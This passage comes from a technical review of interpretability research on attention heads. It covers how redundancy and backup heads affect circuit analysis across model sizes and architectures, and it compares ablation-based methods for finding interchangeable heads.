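These results show that the number of heads in a circuit rises with model size, but not that their share of all heads does. Pythia-160M has 144 heads and Pythia-2.8B has 1,024, so a circuit would have to grow about sevenfold between them to keep the same share. Larger models don't always have more heads, either. Pythia-1B has only 128. The tasks were also easy enough for small models to do, and Tigges and colleagues warn that harder ones might show different trends.

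The number of heads involved does not rise with model size for every behaviour. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) looked for induction heads, which attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. Xu removed every head that attended to that position at least 50 times as strongly as a uniform baseline. This removed 11 of 384 heads in Pythia-410M, but only 3 of 128 in Pythia-1B and 3 of 256 in OLMo 1B, a model from a different developer. In all three models, accuracy on repeated random tokens fell to almost nothing.

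The exact head counts are fragile because both models had low accuracy before any ablation. Pythia-1B predicted the right token 4.05% of the time, and OLMo 1B did so 1% of the time, or on 20 of the 2,000 test sequences. Removing the ability completely from Pythia-1B required ablating 11 heads, while two heads accounted for nearly all of it in OLMo 1B. Models of about the same size can therefore differ severalfold in how many heads they use for the same behaviour.

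Redundancy also appears in models much smaller than those where it is usually a concern. Xu trained a model of 51 million parameters to retrieve a code word from earlier in a text, and found four heads in its first layer that did so. Removing each head alone lowered accuracy from 0.84 by amounts that add up to 0.37, but removing all four together lowered it by 0.69. Training the same architecture with different random seeds produced different sets of heads, some in the last layers and others spread over several layers, so chance in training also affects which heads carry out a behaviour.

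The GPT-2 models offer better support for the idea that compensation grows with size. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) compares removing the five strongest induction heads with removing the whole community of heads around them. GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large compensated most strongly for the loss of the five. In four other models, removing the five heads alone did cause damage. In those models, the damage from removing the five plus the damage from removing the rest of the community was well over the damage from removing the whole community, which suggests that each part needed the other.

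However, the communities are very large, with 184 of the 720 heads in GPT-2 large and 443 of the 1,024 in Pythia-2.8B. Removing the Pythia community destroyed 97.1% of the measured ability, compared with 2.9% for an equally large set of other heads. But removing a set matched by layer, which shared 222 heads with the community, destroyed 90.5%. When the set that matters contains more than two-fifths of the model's heads, removing it no longer shows much about where the behaviour is.

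### Two models with 70 billion parameters

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* tested standard circuit analysis methods on the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, which has 5,120 attention heads across 80 layers. The task was to answer multiple-choice questions by giving the letter of the right option. The researchers measured how much each component directly raised the right letter's logit above those of the other three. Thirty-two heads and 13 MLP layers supplied 80% of the total positive effect. Copying the outputs of all 45 components from one prompt into another recovered most of the model's performance.

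The 32 heads are 0.6% of the total, so the end of this circuit is compact. (The figure leaves out heads that act only through other heads.) They fall into four rough groups:

- "Correct letter" heads attend to the label of the right option and copy it to the output.
- "Uniform" heads attend about equally to all four labels.
- "Single letter" heads attend mostly to one fixed label, whichever option is right.
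- "Amplification" heads, in late layers, seem to strengthen information that is already in the residual stream.

Patching then revealed an important earlier head, 24.18. It attends to the text of the correct option and supplies the queries that the correct letter heads use to find the matching label.

Single-head effects were harder to interpret. The total effect of patching a component only loosely matched its direct effect, and for the two components with the largest direct effects, the total effect was much smaller. The researchers had no satisfying explanation, but suspected that later layers weaken overconfident answers or that backup behaviour distorts the results. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, so this mismatch is not evidence that the problem gets worse with model size.

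The researchers also tried to work out what the correct letter heads compute. They could compress the queries and keys of these heads to three dimensions without losing performance, and guessed that those dimensions encode "the Nth item in a list". The compressed heads worked as well as before when the prompts used different separators or left out the introductory sentence. With random capital letters in place of A, B, C and D, they recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. With numbers as labels, Chinchilla itself did badly and the heads contributed almost nothing. The explanation therefore holds for changes in formatting but only partly for changes in labels. This failure has little to do with redundancy, because the researchers had found the right heads and still could not fully explain what those heads do.

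Chinchilla can't be used to measure a trend with size, because the smaller models in its family can't do the task. The seven-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 26% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Any study of redundancy at scale faces this problem, because small models often lack the behaviours that make large models interesting and so can't serve as a comparison.

Removing heads in groups still has large effects at 70 billion parameters. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025) reports accuracy on tasks that models learn from examples in the prompt:

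| Model | Intact | Without induction heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 66.2% | 1.2% | 36.5% |
| Llama2-7B | 75.1% | 0.7% | 48.2% |
| Llama2-13B | 74.8% | 1.2% | 73.5% |
| Llama3-70B | 81.1% | 0.9% | 77.9% |

The two larger models tolerated the loss of random heads far better, but losing their induction heads was just as damaging. They appear to have more heads that these tasks don't need, but not substitutes for the heads they do need. An accuracy near 1% is also worse than guessing among the possible labels, so the ablation probably stopped the models from producing labels at all.

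Pruning seems to offer more direct evidence of spare heads. In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) removed about 70% of the 4,608 heads in OPT-66B, least important first, with little loss of average accuracy on 14 tasks. But they suggest the model may have been undertrained for learning from examples, in which case the spare heads reflect its training as much as its size.

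### Task-specific heads in Llama and Qwen

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, argue that larger models concentrate skills more, not less. They studied six instruction-tuned models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Testing every head of Llama-3.1-8B separately, and repeating the search until it has found five, takes 5,120 evaluations. Bair and colleagues needed only 100 to 200, because they removed random sets of heads and fitted a linear model to the results:

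accuracy = baseline + (sum of the removed heads' effects) + error

The fitting method pushes most effects to zero, on the assumption that only a few heads matter for any one skill. It treats interactions between heads as error, so it cannot identify which heads substitute for which. But each head's estimated effect is an average over runs in which other heads are also missing, so the method has some chance of detecting a backup head.

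After finding the five most important heads for each skill, they removed all five together. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points:

| Model | School mathematics | Code | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.8 | 6.9 | 73.0 | 32.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.8 | 10.4 | 36.0 | 20.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.6 | 11.7 | 80.0 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.7 | 49.0 | 21.8 | 17.4 |
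| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.5 | 34.9 | 61.2 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 23.3 | 36.0 | 32.6 | 30.1 |

Average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by less than four points in every case, so skills can depend heavily on a few heads in models of this size. In Llama-3.1-8B, two of the 1,024 heads accounted for a 35% drop in mathematics, and earlier work had independently found that they attend to the first and second numbers in a sum.

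The figures do not show that concentration rises with size. The loss rises steadily with size only for code in Llama and rhyming in Qwen, and it falls steadily for rhyming in Llama. The largest Qwen model lost less in mathematics than the smallest. Repeated searches also gave quite different results, with a standard deviation of up to 30 points for swearing. Because the losses are in percentage points, a weak model has less accuracy to lose, which may explain the low figures for Llama-3.2-1B in mathematics and code. The table does show that removing five heads can still cause large losses in a model with 1,920 of them.

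Bair and colleagues also suggest that some task-specific heads appear only at larger scale. They tested models on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In the 1B and 3B Llama models, one or two heads dominated all three subjects. Removing a single head reduced accuracy to chance on these questions and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but left performance on other language benchmarks intact. The head seems to handle the multiple-choice format rather than any one subject.

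They found no such head in Llama-3.1-8B, where the effects were weak, the heads for the three subjects overlapped, and no method produced a large drop. This is weak evidence for new subject-specific heads, since no head in the 8B model clearly served one subject. The loss of a single necessary head in the larger model is better supported, and it is what we would expect if larger models have more redundant heads. It could equally mean that the larger model spreads the computation across more heads, none of them interchangeable. Ablating heads jointly could distinguish these explanations.

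For reasoning tasks, *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) also considers whether larger models might degrade more gradually as heads are removed. In Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, removing targeted heads still did more damage than removing random ones.

### Pythia against Qwen2.5

Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that the design of the attention layer, rather than model size, determines how concentrated a circuit is. In standard multi-head attention, which the Pythia models use, every head has its own queries, keys and values. The Qwen2.5 models use grouped-query attention (GQA), in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. Developers adopted GQA to save memory, because a model has to store the keys and values of every earlier token while it generates text.

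Venkatesh compared three sizes from each family on three tasks. The IOI test used 500 sentences. The induction test used 200 random sequences with a repeated pair of tokens. The factual test drew on 493 statements with one-token answers, such as "The capital of France is", and Venkatesh ran it twice, once on the facts that each model knew and once on the facts that all three models in a family knew. The main measure is the number of heads that had to go, most damaging first, to destroy 80% of performance:

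| Model | IOI | Induction | Facts this model knows | Facts the family knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The families look very different. The factual result for Qwen2.5-0.5B is uncertain because the paper's text lists eight heads but its table lists one. Venkatesh describes a "phase transition" between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, above which factual recall depends on a single bottleneck in the first layer. When attention in that layer was removed, the smallest model lost 36.4% of its accuracy and the two larger ones lost 97.2% and 92.8%. Three model sizes are too few to distinguish a sudden transition from a gradual change or from a difference between particular training runs.

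The Pythia rows show that larger models are not always harder to analyse. Only induction needed more heads as size increased, and even there the share of all heads fell from 5.7% in the 1.4B model to 2.7% in the 6.9B. (Pythia-160M failed the induction test, so its entry means little.) For facts that every model in the family recalled, the share of heads needed fell from 94% to 13% to 9% as size increased. On IOI, the most important head accounted for roughly 37%, 57% and 46% of the margin, with no steady decline as size increased.

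The number of heads needed depended heavily on the choice of facts. In Pythia-6.9B, 4 heads were enough for the facts that the model itself could recall, but 93 were needed for the easier facts that all three models could recall. A count that varies this much within one model is a weak basis for comparing two model families.

### Whether grouped-query attention explains the difference

Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and that isolating GQA's effect would require matched models trained with and without it. The factual prompts also differed, with Pythia completing sentences and Qwen answering questions.

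A more basic problem is that one "head" in the Qwen rows is not the same thing as one head in the Pythia rows. With h query heads and n key-value heads in a layer, each key-value head serves r = h/n query heads, and

key-value head used by query head q = q/r, rounded down

Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads and 4 key-value heads per layer, so r is 7 and query heads 0 to 6 share one set of keys and values. The experiment zeroed values, so removing one key-value head disabled all seven query heads that share it. The ranking of heads reflects this. The 7B model's five most important IOI heads, heads 0.1 to 0.5, all share one key-value head, as do the top five in each of the other two Qwen models.

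Six removals could therefore disable up to 42 query heads in Qwen2.5-7B and up to 36 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 22 and 28 in Pythia. If each removal was of a separate key-value head, the six make up 5.4% of all key-value heads in Qwen2.5-7B and 10.7% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, so the effect is no more concentrated than in Pythia. The shared keys and values may still be a bottleneck, and the key-value head may be the right unit to study for some purposes. But Qwen may need fewer removals on induction only because each one removes a larger unit.

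The first-layer bottleneck may also not be specific to IOI. Every later layer reads the first layer's output, so damage there can disrupt almost anything. Venkatesh removed randomly chosen middle-layer heads as a control for IOI, and this did no harm. But far fewer components depend on a middle-layer head, so this control can't show that the first-layer head is specific to the task. Better controls would be removing another key-value head in the first layer and testing unrelated tasks.

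There are signs that the damage is general. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, head 0.6 is the most important head for both identifying names and recalling facts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top heads for the two tasks, 0.1 and 0.0, belong to the same group. Bair and colleagues found that some heads in the first two layers were important for many skills, and called them universal heads. One of them, head 0.3 in Qwen2.5-7B, is in the same group as 0.0 and 0.1. Removing it alone lowered scores by 40.5 points in mathematics and 43.5 in code, but only 5.1 on general benchmarks. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing a universal head made the model repeat sentences and write the same function whatever the question.

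Automated circuit searches can pick up such heads too. In Llama-3.2-3B, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds three heads that appear in the circuits for all six tasks it examines. One of them, 4.10, is an attention sink, which puts most of its attention on a token such as the first one regardless of content. A large ablation effect for such a head is weak evidence about how the model solves any particular task.

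General damage to the model would also explain why the Qwen results are so stable. Venkatesh reports that the same heads dominate on easy and hard facts, and suggests that safety monitors could rely on such circuits. But a head whose removal disrupts nearly everything the model does will rank first on every set of prompts.

The IOI results need particular caution because the models barely did the task. Their average margins ranged from 0.29 to 1.37, compared with 3.56 for GPT-2 small in the original study. At a margin of 0.29, the right name is only about 1.3 times as likely as the wrong one. After the ablation, the two smaller Qwen models preferred the wrong name. Losing only the information about which name is right should bring the margin to around zero, so the ablation must also have exposed or created a bias towards the wrong name.

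Other models with GQA do not share the pattern. Gao and Gao found no single head in Qwen3-4B whose removal did much damage. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three model families that all use GQA. In Qwen3, removing heads with an identified role did far more harm than removing random ones. In Llama 3.1, the damage had already levelled off after eight heads were removed, and the roles were hard to tell apart. In Mistral, removing even random heads caused a sharp deterioration. Since the three families have broadly the same attention design, something else must account for these differences. Venkatesh's data support the conclusion that size alone does not determine how concentrated a circuit is, but they do not establish that GQA does.

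### Heads in newer attention designs

With GQA, an analyst can remove either a single query head or a key-value head that a group of query heads shares. Removing one query head's output leaves the rest of its group working, as in standard attention, while removing the key-value head disables the whole group. Heads in the same group may also be more likely to substitute for one another, because they read the same values. Bair and colleagues sometimes found several heads for one skill in the same group, including mathematics heads in Qwen2.5-3B and rhyming heads in Qwen2.5-7B. If these heads can replace one another, removing them one at a time would understate what the group does.

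Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, saves memory in a different way. The layer compresses the residual stream at each position j into a short vector, and each head h builds its own keys and values from it:

c_j = W_D x_j

key = U_h c_j, value = V_h c_j

The heads keep separate values, so an experimenter can still remove one head's output without changing the others. But every head depends on the same compressed vector, c_j. Changing c_j is closer to ablating the information the whole layer gets from one token than to ablating one head, so the result should not count as a single-head result.

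Linear attention departs further from the standard picture. Instead of comparing each new token with all the earlier ones, a head keeps a running memory, a matrix M of fixed size. In the simplest version,

M_i = M_(i−1) + v_i k_iᵀ

output at position i = M_i q_i = Σ_j (k_j · q_i) v_j

where q, k and v are the query, key and value vectors. The sum looks like ordinary attention without the softmax. The weights need not add up to one, so deleting one token's contribution does not automatically raise the others, and the compensation that Edin and colleagues found inside softmax heads has no direct counterpart.

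Most current versions also let the memory fade or overwrite old entries, which makes heads harder to study. An early token's contribution then depends on every token the head has processed since, so an analyst cannot compute an attention pattern from one query and one set of keys alone. Removing one token's entry can also change what the head later overwrites.

Hybrid models such as Qwen3-Next use linear attention in most layers and full attention in the rest. Information from an early token can reach the output through either kind of layer. An analyst who examined only the full-attention heads, because their patterns are easier to read, could miss a linear-attention layer that carries the same information.

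These possibilities follow from the equations, but experiments on older designs can't confirm them. Venkatesh, Bair and colleagues, Xu, and Tigges and colleagues all worked with standard or grouped-query attention. The largest open model in any of the ablation experiments described here is Llama3-70B, while the largest open-weight models now have hundreds of billions of parameters.

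## Ablating heads in groups

Ablating one head at a time can miss heads that can replace one another. Ablating several at once can reveal them, but the number of combinations grows quickly with group size. The 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla has 5,120 heads, so testing each head alone takes 5,120 runs per prompt, testing every pair takes about 13.1 million, and testing every triple takes about 22 billion. Practical methods therefore test only a small selection of groups or estimate the joint effects indirectly.

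### Greedy removal and averaging

A greedy search removes components one at a time and doesn't revisit earlier decisions. ACDC, a widely used example, starts at the output and works backwards through the connections between components. It removes each connection in turn and restores it only if the removal changes the model's output by more than a set threshold. This requires one run per connection.

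Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, explain what happens when either of two heads, A and B, can supply the whole answer. If a greedy search removes A first, the answer doesn't change, so the search discards A. Removing B as well then eliminates the answer, so the search keeps B. Starting with B would have kept A instead. The search therefore finds one of the two heads, whereas ablating each head separately would find neither.

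Shapley values, which come from game theory, remove the dependence on order by averaging a head's effect over all removal orders. Suppose A and B can each supply a margin of 3 alone. Removing A lowers the margin by 0 if A is removed first and by 3 if B is already gone, so A's Shapley value is 1.5, and so is B's. Two heads that each independently add 1.5 to the margin would have the same values, so Shapley values show that the heads matter but not that they are redundant. If n heads are interchangeable, each has a value of only 3/n, so a large redundant group can look like a collection of minor heads.

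An exact Shapley value requires testing every possible set of heads, so analysts have to sample. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, tried a related method that removes each component with probability p and computes

estimated effect of u = (average damage when the removed set includes u) − (average damage when it does not)

They prove that, if components interact only in pairs, this equals u's separate effect plus p times the sum of its interactions with all the others. They treat the second term as a bias, but it is the useful part for an analyst looking for backups, and it is small when p is small. With four interchangeable heads, removing one matters only if the other three are also missing, which happens in one sample in a thousand at p = 0.1. Raising p to 0.5 increases this to one in eight, but each sample then removes about half the model.

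### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues avoid searching over groups by starting from heads that the analyst already knows to be important. Their method, conditional co-ablation or CoAx, removes this "primary set" S and looks for other heads whose effects grow as a result. It has five steps:

1. Run the intact model on a set of prompts and record its logits, z₀.
2. Remove each remaining head u separately and record the change, δ_u = z₀ − z_u.
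3. Remove all of S together and record the new logits, z_S.
4. Remove S and u together, for each u, and record the further change, δ_u|S = z_S − z_S+u.
5. Rank the heads by how much their effect has grown:

score(u) = E(δ_u|S) − E(δ_u)

E measures the size of a change v in the logits:

E(v) = average over prompts of Σ_i p_i (v_i − v̄)²

Here p_i is the intact model's probability for token i, and v̄ is the average of v weighted by those probabilities. Subtracting v̄ removes any equal shift in all the logits, because such a shift doesn't change the model's probabilities. Computing the score does not require knowing the right answer.

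The method takes two runs per candidate head plus two shared runs. That comes to 284 runs for GPT-2 small with its three name movers as S, and a model with 5,120 heads would need a little over 10,000. Using 48 prompts on a single GPU, Gong and colleagues scored GPT-2 small in about six seconds and Llama-3.1-8B in six minutes.

This method takes little compute because it measures the sum of several interactions without measuring each one. With three heads in S, the change in u's effect on the logits is exactly the sum of seven interactions: u with each of the three heads, with each pair of them, and with all three. Terms with opposite signs can cancel. The sum also leaves out interactions among the candidates. If two backups can each cover fully for S, removing either one alone still has no effect, so both score zero and the search misses them. The analyst can reduce this risk by adding the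 heads found so far to S and repeating the search.

### How well CoAx recovers the known backups

Gong and colleagues tested the ranking against the eight backup name movers that Wang and colleagues documented. They report ROC-AUC, the probability that a random backup ranks above a random non-backup head. CoAx reached 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best attribution score computed on the intact model. Measuring each head's effect only after removing the name movers gave 0.758, because heads that were already important also rank high. A gradient-based score reached 0.938 when they compared it before and after the removal in the same way. Most of the improvement therefore comes from comparing scores before and after the removal, not from the particular measure of damage.

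The top of the ranking is less accurate than you would expect from the AUC, because only 8 of the 141 candidates are documented backups. Four of those backups ranked in the top 8, and about six ranked in the top 20.

A large disturbance of any kind might make the same heads more important. To test this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in how much they reduced the margin, and in how far they shifted the output. Using these sets as S gave an average AUC of 0.40, slightly worse than guessing, so the result depends on which heads are ablated. The method also tolerates some error in S. The AUC was 0.94 with only one name mover in S, and adding four unrelated heads to the correct three lowered it to 0.74.

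The labels give CoAx an advantage because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list of five dormant heads using only measurements on the intact model. On this list, CoAx reached 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

Two other checks complicate the claim that finding backups requires removing something. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend to the right name from the last word gave an AUC of 0.96 on the documented backups, and ranking them by how closely their activity followed that of the name movers gave 0.93. Both measurements come from the intact model, and neither is among the scores that Gong and colleagues' proof covers. However, the first requires knowing what a name mover does, and the second requires knowing which heads are name movers. When analysts already understand a head's role,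 looking for similar heads may work as well as CoAx.

### Completing the circuit

A complete circuit should respond to the removal of heads as the full model does. Gong and colleagues measured how far the margin fell when they removed the name movers, first in the full model and then in a circuit with every other head mean-ablated. For the circuit without backups, the gap between the two falls was 0.47. Adding the eight heads that CoAx ranked highest reduced the gap to 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the documented circuit. Adding eight random heads gave a gap of 0.50.

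However, adding the eight heads with the largest effects after the removal reduced the gap further, to 0.18, and only one of those eight was a documented backup. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that the added heads are the right ones. The test is also much easier than the original completeness criterion because it covers a single removal rather than every subset of the circuit.

A second test compared the effect of removing the name movers and the CoAx heads with that of removing the name movers and the documented backups. The resulting margins differed by 0.99 on average, compared with 1.24 when random heads were removed instead of the CoAx heads, a modest improvement given the intact margin of 2.57. The match was better for the whole output distribution, where the divergence was 0.17 for CoAx heads and 0.47 for random heads.

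### Results beyond the name movers

No other circuit has a comparable list of backup heads, so Gong and colleagues measured repair directly. After removing a primary set of heads, they fixed one remaining head's output at its value in the intact model and recorded how much further performance fell. They did this for four kinds of head (name movers, S-inhibition, induction and duplicate token heads), using three forms of prompt for each.

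The CoAx score agreed with measured repair in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123 (0.204 for name movers and 0.030 for duplicate token heads). So even on the circuit where CoAx finds the documented backups well, its ranking only weakly predicts how much repair each head provides.

They also tested eight other models on repeated sequences of random tokens. In each model, they took the four strongest induction heads as the primary set, removed ten more heads chosen by each method, and compared the total damage with the damage when the ten extra heads were chosen at random. A value of 1 means the method did no better than random choice. AtP* is a gradient-based estimate from Kramár and colleagues, explained below.

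| Model | CoAx | Single ablation | AtP* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.88 | 2.04 | 1.89 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.57 | 6.56 | 4.41 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.98 | 3.94 | 3.76 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 4.60 | 8.76 | 7.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.99 | 2.74 | 2.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.46 | 3.15 | 22.36 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.80 | 2.55 | 3.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.89 | 3.82 | 2.11 |

CoAx beat random selection in all eight models, but it beat single ablation in only five, one of them very narrowly. Averaged over model families, AtP* scored slightly higher than CoAx, at 6.86 against 6.70. The test does not isolate backups, because heads that were already important in the intact model also add to the total damage. It shows that CoAx finds useful heads in other models, but not that it finds backups there that methods using less compute miss.

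### Gradient methods that allow for compensation

A gradient can approximate the effect of patching every component from two forward passes and one backward pass. The method, called attribution patching, uses

estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient of the output

When later layers compensate for a head, a small error in the gradient can cause a large error in this estimate. Suppose a head contributes 3 directly and later layers cancel 2.7 of it, so the true total effect is 0.3. If the gradient overstates the cancellation by 10%, the estimate is 3 − 2.97 = 0.03, a tenth of the true value, and the head drops down the ranking.

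AtP* includes a correction for this called GradDrop. Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, each time blocking the gradient through one layer's contribution to the residual stream. They then combine the absolute values:

score = 1/(L − 1) × Σ_ℓ |estimate with layer ℓ blocked|

Suppose the model in the example has 24 layers and a single later layer does all the cancelling. Blocking that layer gives 3, blocking the head's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 22 gives 0.03. The score is (3 + 0.66)/23, or about 0.16, five times the uncorrected estimate.

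Kramár and colleagues tested this on Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In the largest model, GradDrop recovered some MLP neurons whose importance the plain gradient had greatly underestimated. Two of the most important had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as expected if later layers were cancelling the direct effects. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because the near-exact cancellation tended to occur on particular prompts, so they recommend leaving it out for such averages.

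GradDrop helps with a primary head whose contribution later layers cancel. It helps much less with a dormant backup, because blocking a gradient changes no activations, so the backup stays dormant in every pass. In Gong and colleagues' test, none of AtP*'s eight top-ranked heads was a documented backup. Kramár and colleagues also aimed to approximate single-component patching, so even a perfect estimate would miss whatever single-component patching misses.

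GIM, Edin and colleagues' method for handling redundancy inside the softmax, changes the backward pass in three ways without affecting the model's predictions. It holds the normalisation divisor fixed, which removes the rescaling effect. It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two computed quantities, such as a query and a key, to split the credit between them. It also recomputes the attention weights at a higher temperature, which makes them more even.

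The third change works by giving more weight to positions that the head had mostly ignored. For example, a head might put attention weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 on positions that contribute 1, 1 and 0 to the answer. The gradient for the first score is then 0.49 × (1 − 0.98), or about 0.01. At a temperature of 2, the weights become roughly 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09, and the gradient is about 0.04, leaving aside a constant factor. The gradient grows because the third position has a different value from the others and now gets more weight. If every position had the same value, the gradient would be zero at any temperature.

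Edin and colleagues report that their method gave more faithful attributions than earlier gradient methods across six datasets and seven models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. They compared it with a version of AtP* that included the softmax correction but not GradDrop, so the results do not show which method handles compensation between layers better. The temperature adjustment concerns several positions feeding one head, and it gives no direct way to find a second head that would take over from the first.

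### Combining noising and denoising

Chen and colleagues take a different approach, classifying the connections into a component by how it combines them. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one, and an ADDER gate sums them. With two inputs, patching one at a time has these effects:

| Gate | Noising one input | Denoising one input |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Large | None |
| OR | None | Large |
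| ADDER | Partial | Partial |

Most automated searches use only noising. Chen and colleagues run both a noising search and a denoising search, then compare the results. Connections that only the noising search finds are AND connections, those that only the denoising search finds are OR connections, and those that both find are ADDER connections. This roughly doubles the computation but avoids testing combinations.

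The scheme also explains why a circuit can be faithful without being complete. The smallest faithful circuit needs every AND and ADDER connection but only one connection from each OR gate, because one is enough to keep the gate working. A complete circuit needs all the OR connections.

On GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues tested three search methods on IOI, subject agreement and completing a range of years. Circuits found by combining noising and denoising were about as faithful as those found by noising alone. Removing the combined circuits damaged the model more than removing noising circuits with the same number of connections, which suggests that fewer substitutes remained outside the combined circuits. The combined method's results also depended less on the random seed. For IOI circuits of 5,000 connections, pairs of ACDC runs differed on average by 127 more connections under noising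 alone than under the combined method.

The gates found in the IOI circuit fit the known roles of the heads. OR gates mostly joined heads of the same type, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. AND gates mostly joined different types, such as the duplicate token and previous-token heads that feed an induction head.

The classification depends on both searches returning about the same number of connections. If the noising search returns many more, some ADDER connections appear only in its results and look like AND connections. Real components also respond by degrees, so whether a connection counts as found depends on the search's threshold. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit is so far mainly theoretical, since the combined circuits are no more faithful than existing ones.

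Denoising works well for finding redundancy when two heads both write the answer in the clean run and later components need only one of them. It is less useful for a backup head that writes almost nothing while the main head is working, because the clean run then has almost no backup output to copy. The IOI backups fall in between because they are only partly dormant. CoAx suits them better because it records what happens after a head is removed.

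### Testing a proposed group

Another option is to find a candidate group with a method that takes little compute, and use ablation only to check it. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) clusters heads that tend to focus their attention on the same inputs, then removes a whole cluster and compares the damage with that from removing each of five random sets of the same size. In this "closure" test, removing a real circuit should raise the loss, and lower both accuracy and the logit of the correct token, more than removing random sets does.

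In OLMo 1B, removing a cluster of ten heads from the first two layers raised the loss on natural text from 6.03 to 7.47 and cut accuracy from 27.8% to 10.4%. Removing random sets of heads slightly improved the loss. The same test ruled out a cluster of 22 heads in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only some of its parameters. Removing these heads improved the loss, even though the cluster had looked statistically convincing.

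The most puzzling case was a group of nine heads in the first four layers of Pythia 1B:

| Measure | Intact | Nine heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 5.955 | 6.005 |
| Accuracy | 27.9% | 21.1% |
| Logit of the correct token | 12.19 | 9.19 |

The loss hardly changed, although the correct token's logit fell by 3. Xu interprets this as redundancy, with later layers reconstructing enough of the missing information to keep the overall prediction steady. Xu recommends using the correct token's logit as the main measure in such tests.

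There is a simpler explanation of the gap. For each prediction,

loss = log Σ_i exp(z_i) − z_target

where z_i is the logit of token i. If the target logit falls by 3.00 and the loss rises by only 0.05, the first term must have fallen by 2.95. The logits of the competing tokens therefore fell by nearly as much as that of the correct one. Lowering every logit by the same amount does not change the model's predictions at all, so most of the fall in the target logit may have no consequence. This is the kind of shift that Gong and colleagues remove from their measure. The fall in accuracy is better evidence that the nine heads matter, because a uniform shift could not have caused it. A logit margin would have avoided the problem too.

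The random controls in the natural-text tests also came from anywhere in the model, while both successful clusters were in early layers. As with Venkatesh's middle-layer controls, the comparison is uneven, and these clusters could do more harm than random sets without forming a distinct circuit. When Xu matched the layers in a test on artificial sequences with Pythia 1B, the gap was real but much smaller. Removing 25 heads raised the loss by 2.69, compared with an average of 1.47 for the controls.

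A closure test can also reject a real circuit whose backups lie outside the proposed group. For example, it could reject the three name movers in GPT-2 small. The same problem affects Xu's finding that previous-token heads had a sharp attention pattern but no function early in Pythia 1B's training. Removing them did no damage, but this would also be true if other heads could already do the same job. Passing the test shows that a group matters, but the group may still be incomplete.

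### Limits of group removal

CoAx requires a primary set, and Gong and colleagues treat finding one as a separate problem. An analyst can start from direct effects for heads that write directly to the output. Gong and colleagues used the recognisable attention pattern for induction heads. An analyst studying an unfamiliar behaviour may have neither direct effects nor a recognisable pattern to start from.

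Removing heads together also gives later layers inputs that did not occur in training. Some of the damage may come from these unfamiliar inputs rather than from the loss of the heads' information. For example, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the heads outside the IOI circuit pushed the output towards the wrong name after the circuit was removed.

Some evidence suggests that this is not the main explanation for small primary sets. CoAx recovered the IOI backups about equally well with four different replacement values, with AUCs from 0.941 to 0.974. Gong and colleagues also weakened the name movers in steps of a quarter. The average damage from ablating a backup rose steadily, from 0.047 with the name movers intact to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and finally 0.104. Because the rise began at the mildest weakening, it is hard to dismiss as an artefact of removing the heads completely. But this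 involved only three of 144 heads, so it offers little reassurance about removing hundreds.

The models are small by current standards. Chen and colleagues used only GPT-2 small, Xu's models had about one billion parameters, and the largest in the other experiments had 8 to 12 billion. For larger models, checking the results is a bigger obstacle than computing them. CoAx needs only about twice as many runs as ordinary single-head ablation, but researchers have a documented list of backup heads for only one task in one model from 2019.

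## Paths and whole layers as units of analysis

An analyst can study units smaller or larger than a head instead of searching for groups of interchangeable heads. The connection from one component to another is a smaller unit, because a head usually feeds many later components. A whole attention layer is a larger one, and removing it removes all its heads together. Both units are already part of the model's architecture, so an analyst can study them without training anything new.

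### One head, two routes

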